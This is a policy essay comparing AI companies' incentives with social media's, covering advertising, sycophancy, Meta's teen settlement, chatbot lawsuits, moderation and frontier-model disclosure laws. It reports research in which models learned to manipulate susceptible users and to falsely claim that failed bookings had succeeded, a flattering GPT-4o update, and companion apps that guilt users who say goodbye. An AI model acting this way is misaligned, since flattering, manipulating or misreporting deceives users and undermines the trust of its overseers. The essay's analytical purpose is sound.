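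Advertising gives companies a reason to surveil their users, because advertisers pay more for a well-described audience. People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, and Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI to choose ads and posts. Removing ads would weaken this motive but would not end data collection. A personal assistant is more useful if it remembers its user, so a company that sells subscriptions also has a reason to keep records.

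Virality is the social media incentive that applies least to AI companies. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, and the product doesn't spread it to millions of others. When Schneier and Sanders discuss virality, they describe AI's effect on social media, where it makes false content cheap to produce. They cite more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to be running on ChatGPT. This is a serious problem, but the AI developer gains little from it, whereas a social network earns money when a post spreads.

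The evidence on lock-in is mixed. An assistant that has learned someone's habits over several years is hard to replace, and some people form close attachments to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it soon restored the old model for paying customers. Business customers are much less attached, and they can often switch their software to a different model easily.

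An AI monopoly looks less likely than it did in 2024, at least for now. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI grew slightly faster in the third (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The two companies count revenue differently, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but Facebook's rivals never caught up with it like this. If a few companies do come to dominate AI, the most likely cause is the cost of computing power rather than users staying on a platform because their friends are there.

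### Who pays AI developers

When Appel compared the two industries' business models, the best-known AI companies offered a basic version free and sold subscriptions to a better one. By late 2026 they had several sources of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for companies, and fees each time other companies' software uses its AI.

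Advertising is the smallest of these that can be measured. In August it brought in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. The higher figure may be a seasonal peak. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts the company's total at about $50 billion, so advertising made up about 4 to 6 percent.

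Business customers matter much more. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* that their share of OpenAI's revenue passed half in the third quarter. That is plausible, since The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also attributes much of the growth to demand for business products. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and said in February 2026 that it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads.

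But a company's average is a poor guide to its incentives with any one user. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and most of them pay nothing. OpenAI can earn money from them only by showing them ads or persuading them to subscribe later, so its incentive with these users is much closer to Facebook's than you would expect from the 5 percent figure. OpenAI promised in January 2026 that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not design the product to maximise time spent. It has had little need to break that promise so far, but the promise will be tested if advertising grows and subscriptions don't.

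### A worked example

Suppose a developer can choose between two chatbot designs. Design A answers the question and stops. A user gets 10 units of benefit from 10 units of use. Design B flatters her and ends every answer with a question. She gets 7 units of benefit from 12 units of use. The table shows what the developer could earn from each design.

| Who pays, and for what | Design A | Design B | The developer picks |
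|---|---|---|---|
| An advertiser, $1 for each unit of use | $10 | $12 | B |
| A subscriber, $1 for each unit of benefit | $10 | $7 | A |
| An employer, $1 for each unit of benefit, less 25 cents of staff time for each unit of use | $7.50 | $4 | A |

The employer dislikes design B most, because it pays for the hours that its staff spend chatting.

The subscriber's row assumes that she knows how much good the product does her. If she instead judges it partly by how much she uses it, giving use a weight *s* between 0 and 1, Design A still seems worth $10 to her because its benefit and use are equal. Design B seems worth 7(1 − *s*) + 12*s*, or 7 + 5*s*. When *s* is above 0.6, B looks better to her, so the developer picks B even without advertisers. A subscription therefore protects users only as far as they can tell whether the product helps them, which is much harder with advice about a marriage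 than with a program that either runs or crashes.

Computing costs, however, reduce the incentive to increase use. A social network can show one more post for almost nothing, but a chatbot's developer has to pay for the chips and electricity behind every answer. If each unit of use costs 25 cents to supply, the subscriber has to give use a weight of more than 0.7 before B earns more. With advertising, B still earns more, $9 against $7.50. But if the cost rose above the dollar that the advertiser pays, the company would lose money on every exchange and would want people to use the chatbot less.

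Employers aren't a perfect safeguard either. Many companies pay by how much they use, which rewards the developer for long answers unless the customer compares its bill with the work done. A manager who measures success by how often staff open the chatbot will also be content with design B.

None of these customers bears the harm that their use of AI does to other people. If a company uses a chatbot to write fake reviews, the company benefits and the people fooled by the reviews are harmed. When employers pay for AI, that can remove the conflict between a developer and its customer without reducing the harm to others.

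### Models that learn to please

The danger of design B is real, because developers train models partly on people's approval. In a common method, people choose which of two answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like it. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but when they can't, the model may learn to tell people what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy.

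Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who both worked on the Twitter audit, ran a more direct test with Marcus Williams and other colleagues. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained small language models on ratings from simulated users in situations such as therapy-like conversations and booking a trip. The models learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it, and to report that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, models learned to identify them and behave properly with everyone else, so a safety test run on typical users could easily miss the problem. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

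These users were simulated, and some were designed to reward bad behaviour. Six months later, OpenAI ran into a milder version of the same problem with real people. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that praised foolish plans and endorsed users' doubts and anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the trial results.

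ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so advertising can't have caused the flattery. OpenAI was using approval as a measure of quality, as a subscriber with a high *s* does. To its credit, OpenAI reversed course within days, whereas Facebook kept its ranking despite its researchers' findings. But the flattery was so blatant that users shared examples widely, and OpenAI might have kept a milder version.

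Experiments suggest that people like sycophantic AI models. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. Participants then discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a more neutral one. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer that removes sycophancy may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

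Batu El and James Zou (2025) examined that competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained models to win over simulated audiences when selling products, running for office and attracting attention on social media. A 6.3 percent gain in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation. This happened even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stick to the truth. The audiences were also language models, so the percentages may not hold for people, but the direction of the effect matches what Milli and colleagues found on Twitter.

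Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, most resemble social media. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied how six of them responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting longer. One of the six, an app designed for mental wellness, used no such tactics, so the behaviour is a design choice rather than inevitable.

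### The race to release better models

AI companies have the same incentive to hold attention as social media companies when users pay nothing or can't judge what they are getting, as with free chatbots with ads, companion apps and personal advice. This incentive applies much less to coding tools and other products that companies buy for results. AI companies have little incentive to spread whatever is most provocative, and so far their users have little reason to stay with a product just because their friends use it.

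AI companies also need a fundamentally better product every few months to keep their customers, a pressure that social media companies felt only weakly. Facebook copied its rivals' features and worried about losing young users, but it didn't need to improve its product so much or so often. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, a focus on agents that automate work, and steep price cuts. Dina reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue that quarter. A company losing that much depends on investors, who are paying for what its future models will do, so it could lose both customers and capital if a new model is delayed.

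AI developers also use their models to help build the next ones, so a lead may grow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can speed up the creation of better AI. He also concludes that Anthropic would slow its development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

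AI companies are in much the same trap that the students described, since none wants to be the only one to slow down. Some delay is still possible. In early December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had put off its next large training run until at least January 2027. A pause of that length hurts a company much less than falling a whole generation behind, so it doesn't show that a company would accept a long delay if its competitors kept going.

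The race also changes what competition policy can achieve. Schneier and Sanders call antitrust law the government's biggest source of leverage over technology companies. That makes sense for social media, where users of a dominant network have no real alternative. But AI users can already choose among competing services, and more rivals would increase the pressure on developers to release models early and to build ones that flatter users. A rule that lets people move their chat history and saved preferences to another service would still be useful, since it weakens lock-in. But it would not make developers spend longer on testing, and if customers prefer a model that agrees with them, it would make switching to that model easier.

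## Which protections won from social media companies would suit chatbots?

In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit from nearly every American state by promising to redesign Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. Lawyers are now bringing similar lawsuits against AI companies. Some of the changes Meta promised would work for chatbots with little alteration, but the best known, a daily time limit, would work badly.

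### How plaintiffs got round Section 230

For about 25 years, most lawsuits over harm from social media failed because of Section 230. Congress passed this law in 1996, after a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, services would have been safer from lawsuits if they had never tried to remove anything. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The defence therefore applies only when another person created the content and the lawsuit blames the company for publishing it.

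Plaintiffs avoided the second part by suing over the product's design. In 2017 three young men died in a car that had been going more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had just opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed, and many users believed that Snap would reward them for passing 100. Parents argued that the filter was dangerous regardless of what anyone posted with it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court agreed that Section 230 did not block the claim, because a company's duty to design a reasonably safe product is separate from its role as a publisher.

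A platform's design is often hard to separate from what it publishes. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases about teenagers and social media, ruled on the platforms' features one by one. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and accounts that were hard to delete. She held that Section 230 blocked claims about endless feeds and the lack of default time limits, because a company could fix those only by publishing less of what its users post.

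Juries began to decide such cases in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used their products since childhood. New Mexico won $942 million from Meta, according to TechSpot. A jury imposed about $375 million of this as a penalty, and a court ordered Meta to pay the rest to address the harm to children's mental health.

### What Meta agreed to

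The states' own trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) and Fortune (2026) list the main terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications during school hours
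- hidden "like" counts
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up
- stronger age checks and parental controls

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment the same day, but the Daily Journal reports that she worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them.

Forty-seven states joined, along with the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made its own deal for $1 billion, which is why many headlines gave a total of $18 billion. New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts". By PPC Land's count, Meta will pay the states between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion, nearly all of it over ten years. The lower figure comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta's shares rose about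 1 percent that day. But the four states at trial had been seeking far more, roughly $200 billion (Calvert, 2026).

The states receive the other $5 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, and pay a matching amount. Meta would then tighten its own limits too. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. But the arrangement does address a real problem. Meta says in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet restrictions on one app move to another, which is probably true even though Meta has an obvious interest in saying so.

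The same device can also weaken protections. A month later, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Alabama therefore has a financial reason to want other states to settle with TikTok, even though Keller finds the company's promises about its product much weaker than Meta's.

Keller's larger objection is that the First Amendment's protection of free speech would prevent legislatures from imposing many of these terms, and that a private settlement avoids this constitutional test. The 2023 ruling partly supports her argument. In it, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the private plaintiffs could not sue for certain changes, including the default time limits and night-time block that Meta later accepted. States may therefore be unable to win the same terms from an AI company that refuses to settle.

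Nobody knows yet whether the changes will help teenagers, and the evidence on how much social media harms them is disputed.

### Time limits and what to restrict instead

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that time limits suit AI. She says in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) that the benefits for teenagers are easier to point to with AI than with social media, because many use AI for tutoring and homework. The Pew Research Center found that 64 percent of American teenagers have used chatbots, most commonly to look things up and get help with schoolwork. About 12 percent had sought emotional support or advice.

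Suppose a student spends 90 minutes on chemistry with a chatbot and then 40 minutes in a romantic role play. A two-hour limit would cut the last ten minutes of the role play, or the last ten minutes of chemistry if she did them in the opposite order.

Time limits don't have a strong record elsewhere either. In 2019, China restricted the hours that minors could play online games. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (David Zendle and colleagues, 2023) examined billions of hours of play and found no credible sign that heavy gaming fell. The data didn't identify which players were minors, so the study could have missed an effect on children, but the result is a reason to be wary of rules that are easy to evade.

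The best reply to Kreps is that a rule can restrict a feature instead of hours of use. OpenAI already bars romantic chats, and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings for the user, on teenagers' accounts, but a student can still work on chemistry all evening. The table applies this approach to some of Meta's other promises.

| Meta's promise | Closest feature of a chatbot | Does it carry over? |
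|---|---|---|
| Hidden "like" counts | None, since other users don't see or rate the conversation | No |
| No notifications in school hours | Messages the app sends to bring a user back | Yes |
| No cosmetic-surgery filters | Tools that edit a user's photo | Yes |
| No counterpart | Romantic role play, claims to have feelings, flattery, pleas not to leave | These need new rules |

The last row matters most because the features that worry people about chatbots are mainly ways of talking, which social media companies never had to design. These are also harder to police than a "like" count, which an engineer can switch off. A developer can train a model to flatter less, but somebody then has to test across many conversations how much it still flatters.

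Time limits make more sense for a product that exists mainly for companionship. Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then removed them about a month later.

### Age checks, teen accounts and parental controls

To offer a separate version for teenagers, a company must know which users are teenagers. OpenAI estimates age from how a person uses ChatGPT, and adults it wrongly places in the teen version can prove their age.

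Even a good age-estimation system makes many mistakes. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of adults. It would put 90 teenagers and 45 adults into the teen version, so a third of the people there would be adults. The other 10 teenagers would still have the adult version.

How much these mistakes matter depends on what the teen version leaves out. If an adult mistaken for a teenager only loses romantic role play for a while, little harm is done, and a rough age estimate is good enough. If the law banned teenagers from chatbots altogether, each mistake would be serious, and companies would probably demand identity documents from far more people, which creates a risk of leaks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos that about 70,000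 users had submitted in disputes over their age. A mild teen version with a rough age check therefore seems better than a ban with a strict one, at least for general-purpose chatbots.

AI companies have introduced teen accounts faster than social media companies did. Instagram launched in 2010, Meta bought it in 2012, and its teen accounts arrived in 2024. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and got teen accounts in August 2026. Huamani and Ortutay suggest that scrutiny of social media may have led AI companies to act sooner. But ChatGPT also spread much faster. Vykhrest (2025) notes in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that it reached 100 million users in two months. OpenAI's lead over Meta is much smaller when measured by how many people were using each product before teen accounts arrived, rather than by years.

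Parental controls have a poor record when they depend on parents to find them. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022, and that few of those teenagers' parents had changed any settings. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company. OpenAI's controls require a parent and child to link their accounts, so they will probably miss many of the teenagers whom Judge Gonzalez Rogers worried about. Protections that are on by default, some of which parents could relax, don't depend on an attentive parent.

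OpenAI's controls can also alert a parent when the system detects signs that a teenager may harm himself. This could save lives, and it is possible only because people tell chatbots so much. It could also lead some teenagers to confide in a chatbot that has no such alerts. Because switching chatbots is easy, rules for a single chatbot would be even easier to get around than rules for a single social network.

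### The same lawsuits against AI companies

Section 230 covers only information from another "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible even in part for creating the information. A lawsuit over a chatbot's words can challenge the defence on this point, because no other user wrote them. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, report that legal experts largely agree that language models won't have social media's protection. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said the same.

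A chatbot's developer chooses the training data, trains the model and shapes its tone, so it is hard to argue that the developer has no part in creating the answers. The developer could still say that the model only rearranges what other people have written, as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a web page. That defence is plausible when the chatbot quotes a website but weak when it composes advice for a particular person.

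In its best-known case, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, and did not rely on Section 230. Megan Garcia had sued the company in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its characters for months, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, and she treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

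States have since sued OpenAI, the largest AI company. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and all but one of its eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

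The states' main charge against OpenAI is deception. They say it called its products safe, especially to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, two charges that closely follow the case against Meta.

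Deception claims are convenient because Section 230 has little bearing on what a company says about its own product. But they penalize the false promise and only indirectly the harm, so a developer could reduce its liability by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer. Claims about defective design don't have this weakness, although it is harder to prove that a design caused a particular injury.

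The charge about flattery is partly plausible, because good evidence shows that models flatter people and that people come back for it. It is less clear that OpenAI meant the flattery to create dependence, since the company withdrew its most flattering update within days. To show intent, the states will need internal documents like those they had in the Meta case.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. It also said it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. That request is fair because users can easily switch chatbots, though a defendant would also have an interest in making it.

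Break reminders deserve particular suspicion. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting a similar feature, "Take a Break", when very few teenagers used it.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. The company that runs one must:

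- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled
- have a published procedure for conversations about suicide, which includes referring people to crisis services
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors

Anyone injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar New York law, which took effect two months earlier, requires notices for users of all ages but does not let individuals sue.

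There is little evidence so far about what these laws have achieved. In July 2027, companies must start sending California's Office of Suicide Prevention reports that include how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number can't show whether anyone called for help or whether the system missed other people who needed it.

The notices are probably the weakest part. When Garcia's son was using Character.AI, it already displayed a warning that everything its characters say is made up. People can know that a chatbot is a machine and still grow attached to it. A teenager who talks to one for two hours every night would never reach the three-hour reminder.

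Washington state passed a law in 2026 that addresses the design more directly and takes effect in January 2027. It requires companies to keep companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Replies that make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye are an obvious target, and a regulator can test for them by saying goodbye to a chatbot several hundred times and reading its replies.

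California considered a much stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. No developer can guarantee that a current model would meet that standard. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it might have led to a total ban on minors using these products, a concern close to Kreps's objection.

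### What content moderators already know

Social media companies have spent two decades deciding which posts to remove, and much of what they learned is useful to AI companies. Their moderators know how people groom children, recruit for terrorist groups and disguise forbidden words. Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, says early systems removed both too much and too little because their designers missed the cultural context, and that the large platforms later brought in regional specialists. An AI company that serves the whole world will need such specialists too. Carozza and Nossel complain that all but one of the members of OpenAI's mental health council came from North America, and that the other was British.

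Carozza and Nossel also want users to be able to object to a false or harmful answer, get a reply, and reach a human in severe cases. They call AI companies' content policies "paper-thin", comparing OpenAI's guidelines of just over 1,000 words with Meta's 80 or so pages of rules for social media. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI also publishes its Model Spec, a far longer account of how its models should behave. Carozza and Nossel praise outside review, but they also provide it, as members of the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its content decisions.

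Hash sharing, one of content moderators' best tools, would only partly suit chatbots. When a company finds a terrorist video, it computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and shares it so that others can block copies. Vykhrest regrets that the industry took years to set up this exchange, despite large amounts of material from the Islamic State. Hashes work because people upload the same file repeatedly. They can help AI companies screen uploads and remove known abuse images from training data, but a model writes a new text each time, so its output won't match any hash on the list. AI companies would do better to share descriptions of methods, such as a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

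Social media moderators also rely on users to report bad posts. A conversation with a chatbot has no bystanders, and a user who asked for help with a violent plan won't report receiving it. So the developer has to look for harmful conversations itself, which means software, and sometimes staff, must read private conversations.

On the other hand, an AI company has more control over content than a social network does, because it can retrain its model to make a kind of answer rare, while a social network's users write their own posts. But the AI company also has to decide what the model should write instead. A moderator can delete a post that encourages suicide, but when a teenager tells a chatbot that he wants to die, a bare refusal may leave him worse off. The developer therefore needs advice from people who answer crisis lines as well as from people who remove posts.

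Moderators usually judge one post at a time, but the worst cases with chatbots developed over weeks or months, often through messages that would each have passed review. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Single-question safety tests would miss this, so developers need to test conversations hundreds of messages long.

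## What should developers have to disclose, and to whom?

The week Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. No law required it to do so. Developers often learn of such problems first, so many proposed AI laws begin by requiring them to publish what they know. The case for this requirement rests largely on older industries that hid evidence of harm, and on what happened when outsiders tried to study social media.

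### Industries that knew first

In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and asked a group of academics what California should do instead. Their answer, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes its main lessons from tobacco, energy and the early internet.

In the 1950s independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed the danger, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed doubts about the science. They also lobbied to keep the first federal warning, in 1966, to a single mild line. Internal papers reached the public in large numbers only in 1994, when a paralegal leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson. Lawsuits later forced the industry to release millions more. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and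 territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues infer that companies should have to share their internal research on risks, and that an independent party should verify their claims.

The oil industry knew about climate change by 1968, when a study for its American trade association linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later made projections of global warming, 63 to 83 percent of which proved accurate. In public the company called such projections speculative, and the contrast became widely known only in 2015, when journalists published internal documents. The California report concludes from this that risks should be assessed independently. This is a better lesson than simply requiring companies to publish, because Exxon's scientists had published some of their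 findings in academic journals, where few voters or legislators saw them.

The early internet shows that publishing a danger can achieve very little. Nobody hid its weaknesses. In 1976 a computing journal described 339 computer crimes from a single year and explained why operating systems were so hard to secure, but little changed. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and it disabled or slowed 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. By the time businesses depended on the internet, its insecure design was too widespread to replace. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should act while a design is still easy to change.

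We can't tell from these histories how often companies conceal harm, since Bommasani and colleagues chose two of them for their report because companies had concealed harm. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, is among the report's critics. But Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies, and they note that many developers have published safety plans.

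A bigger difference is that cigarette makers had decades to study one product, while an AI developer may release a model whose abilities it has only begun to understand. Requiring the developer to disclose its records would reveal only the dangers it had looked for, so outsiders also need to be able to test the model for others.

### Access to social media, given and taken away

For years, social media companies decided for themselves what outside researchers could see. In 2021 Facebook acknowledged that a large data set it had given to academics left out about half of its American users. The same year, it held back a report on its most viewed posts, which showed that the top link was a news story about a doctor who died after a Covid vaccination. Facebook published the report only after *The New York Times* obtained a copy.

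Researchers at New York University collected data on Facebook's political ads without the company's help. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads they were shown and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its other research tools. The company cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. Two days later an official at the commission replied that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

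In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading fastest. Its replacement has some richer data, but researchers have to apply for access, and most commercial newsrooms don't qualify.

The European Union's Digital Services Act replaced this goodwill with duties, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. A platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks it creates, pay for an independent audit every year, and publish the results. It must also let researchers study data that is already public. Getting private data takes several steps:

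1. A researcher sends a national regulator a plan to study a serious risk, says who is funding the work, and shows that the data will be safe.
2. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to object that this would expose trade secrets or weaken security. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request.

By the end of 2025 these duties had produced many documents but little new access to data. The first audits came out in late 2024. Platforms also have to log their moderation decisions in a public database, and Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353 million entries that eight platforms made in its first 100 days. Many entries were inconsistent, and those from X, formerly Twitter, were the most inconsistent. The procedure for getting access to private data did not start until October 2025. That month the European Commission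 reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made even public data too hard to obtain. In December it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law, partly for obstructing researchers.

That is a slow start, but mandatory publication has already let people find bad entries in the database. Nobody could have checked X's figures against each other if X had been free to withhold them.

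### Reports on models

Outsiders can study an AI model more easily than a social network in one respect, because anyone with an account can ask it thousands of questions. But they can't see what other people ask it, what data it was trained on, or what its developer found in testing.

In 2024 Bommasani and others proposed that developers publish Foundation Model Transparency Reports, modelled on the reports that social media companies issue about their moderation. To correct the faults of those earlier reports, they proposed that an outside body decide what developers must include, that every developer use the same format, and that each number come with an explanation of how the company calculated it. A company following these rules could not quietly omit a quarter in which the top story was embarrassing.

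The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how far developers are from being transparent voluntarily. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The rise suggests that public scoring can shame companies into disclosing more, but the effect may not last. IBM scored 95, while Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and disclosed nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they do to reduce those risks. Large frontier developers tend to score in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom but have no reason to aim for the top.

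A developer's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell only to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on questions about how they build their models. The index covers only four such companies, but there is a plausible reason for the gap. A bank, unlike a person using a free chatbot, can refuse to sign a contract until it learns where a model's data came from. IBM also has less to lose from disclosure because it isn't racing to build the most capable model. Revealing training data may also help authors sue a developer, and Anthropic's copyright settlement gives others a strong reason not to disclose theirs.

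### Protecting people who test models

A researcher who wants to find out whether a chatbot will help make a weapon has to ask it to. That request looks just like an attack, and many developers' terms of service forbid it. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen when he showed that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in 2024, a promise that people who meet stated conditions will not be sued or punished. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report their findings responsibly. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, or at least to let somebody independent review a suspension. The second promise matters because lawsuits are rare and a suspension ends a project immediately. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in support.

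An attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for people in advance, and judging everyone else by their conduct. Computer security has worked much this way for years. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law.

A safe harbour protects the tester, but the findings still have to reach people who can use them. In 2025 a group led by Longpre proposed handling flaws in AI models as the software industry handles security bugs. A researcher would fill in a standard report, the developer would run a programme to receive it, and a central body would pass it on to other companies with the same problem. The last step matters because, according to the California report, a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on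 other models too.

Telling a developer about a flaw before publishing it can work well, as a case from 2023 shows. Researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever eventually made it print pieces of its training data, including strangers' contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days, a common deadline in software security, before they published.

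The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can usually find the faulty line of code and fix it. A developer that trains a model to refuse one request can't be sure the model will refuse a reworded version. If the developer has already published the model's weights, it also can't repair the copies other people have. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Leaking a phone number clearly does, but it's less clear how much flattery is too much.

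### What three states make developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was an attempt to carry out the California report's recommendations, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

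All three laws concern frontier models, which California and Illinois define as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan for managing catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
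| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| New protections for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 and 2028 |

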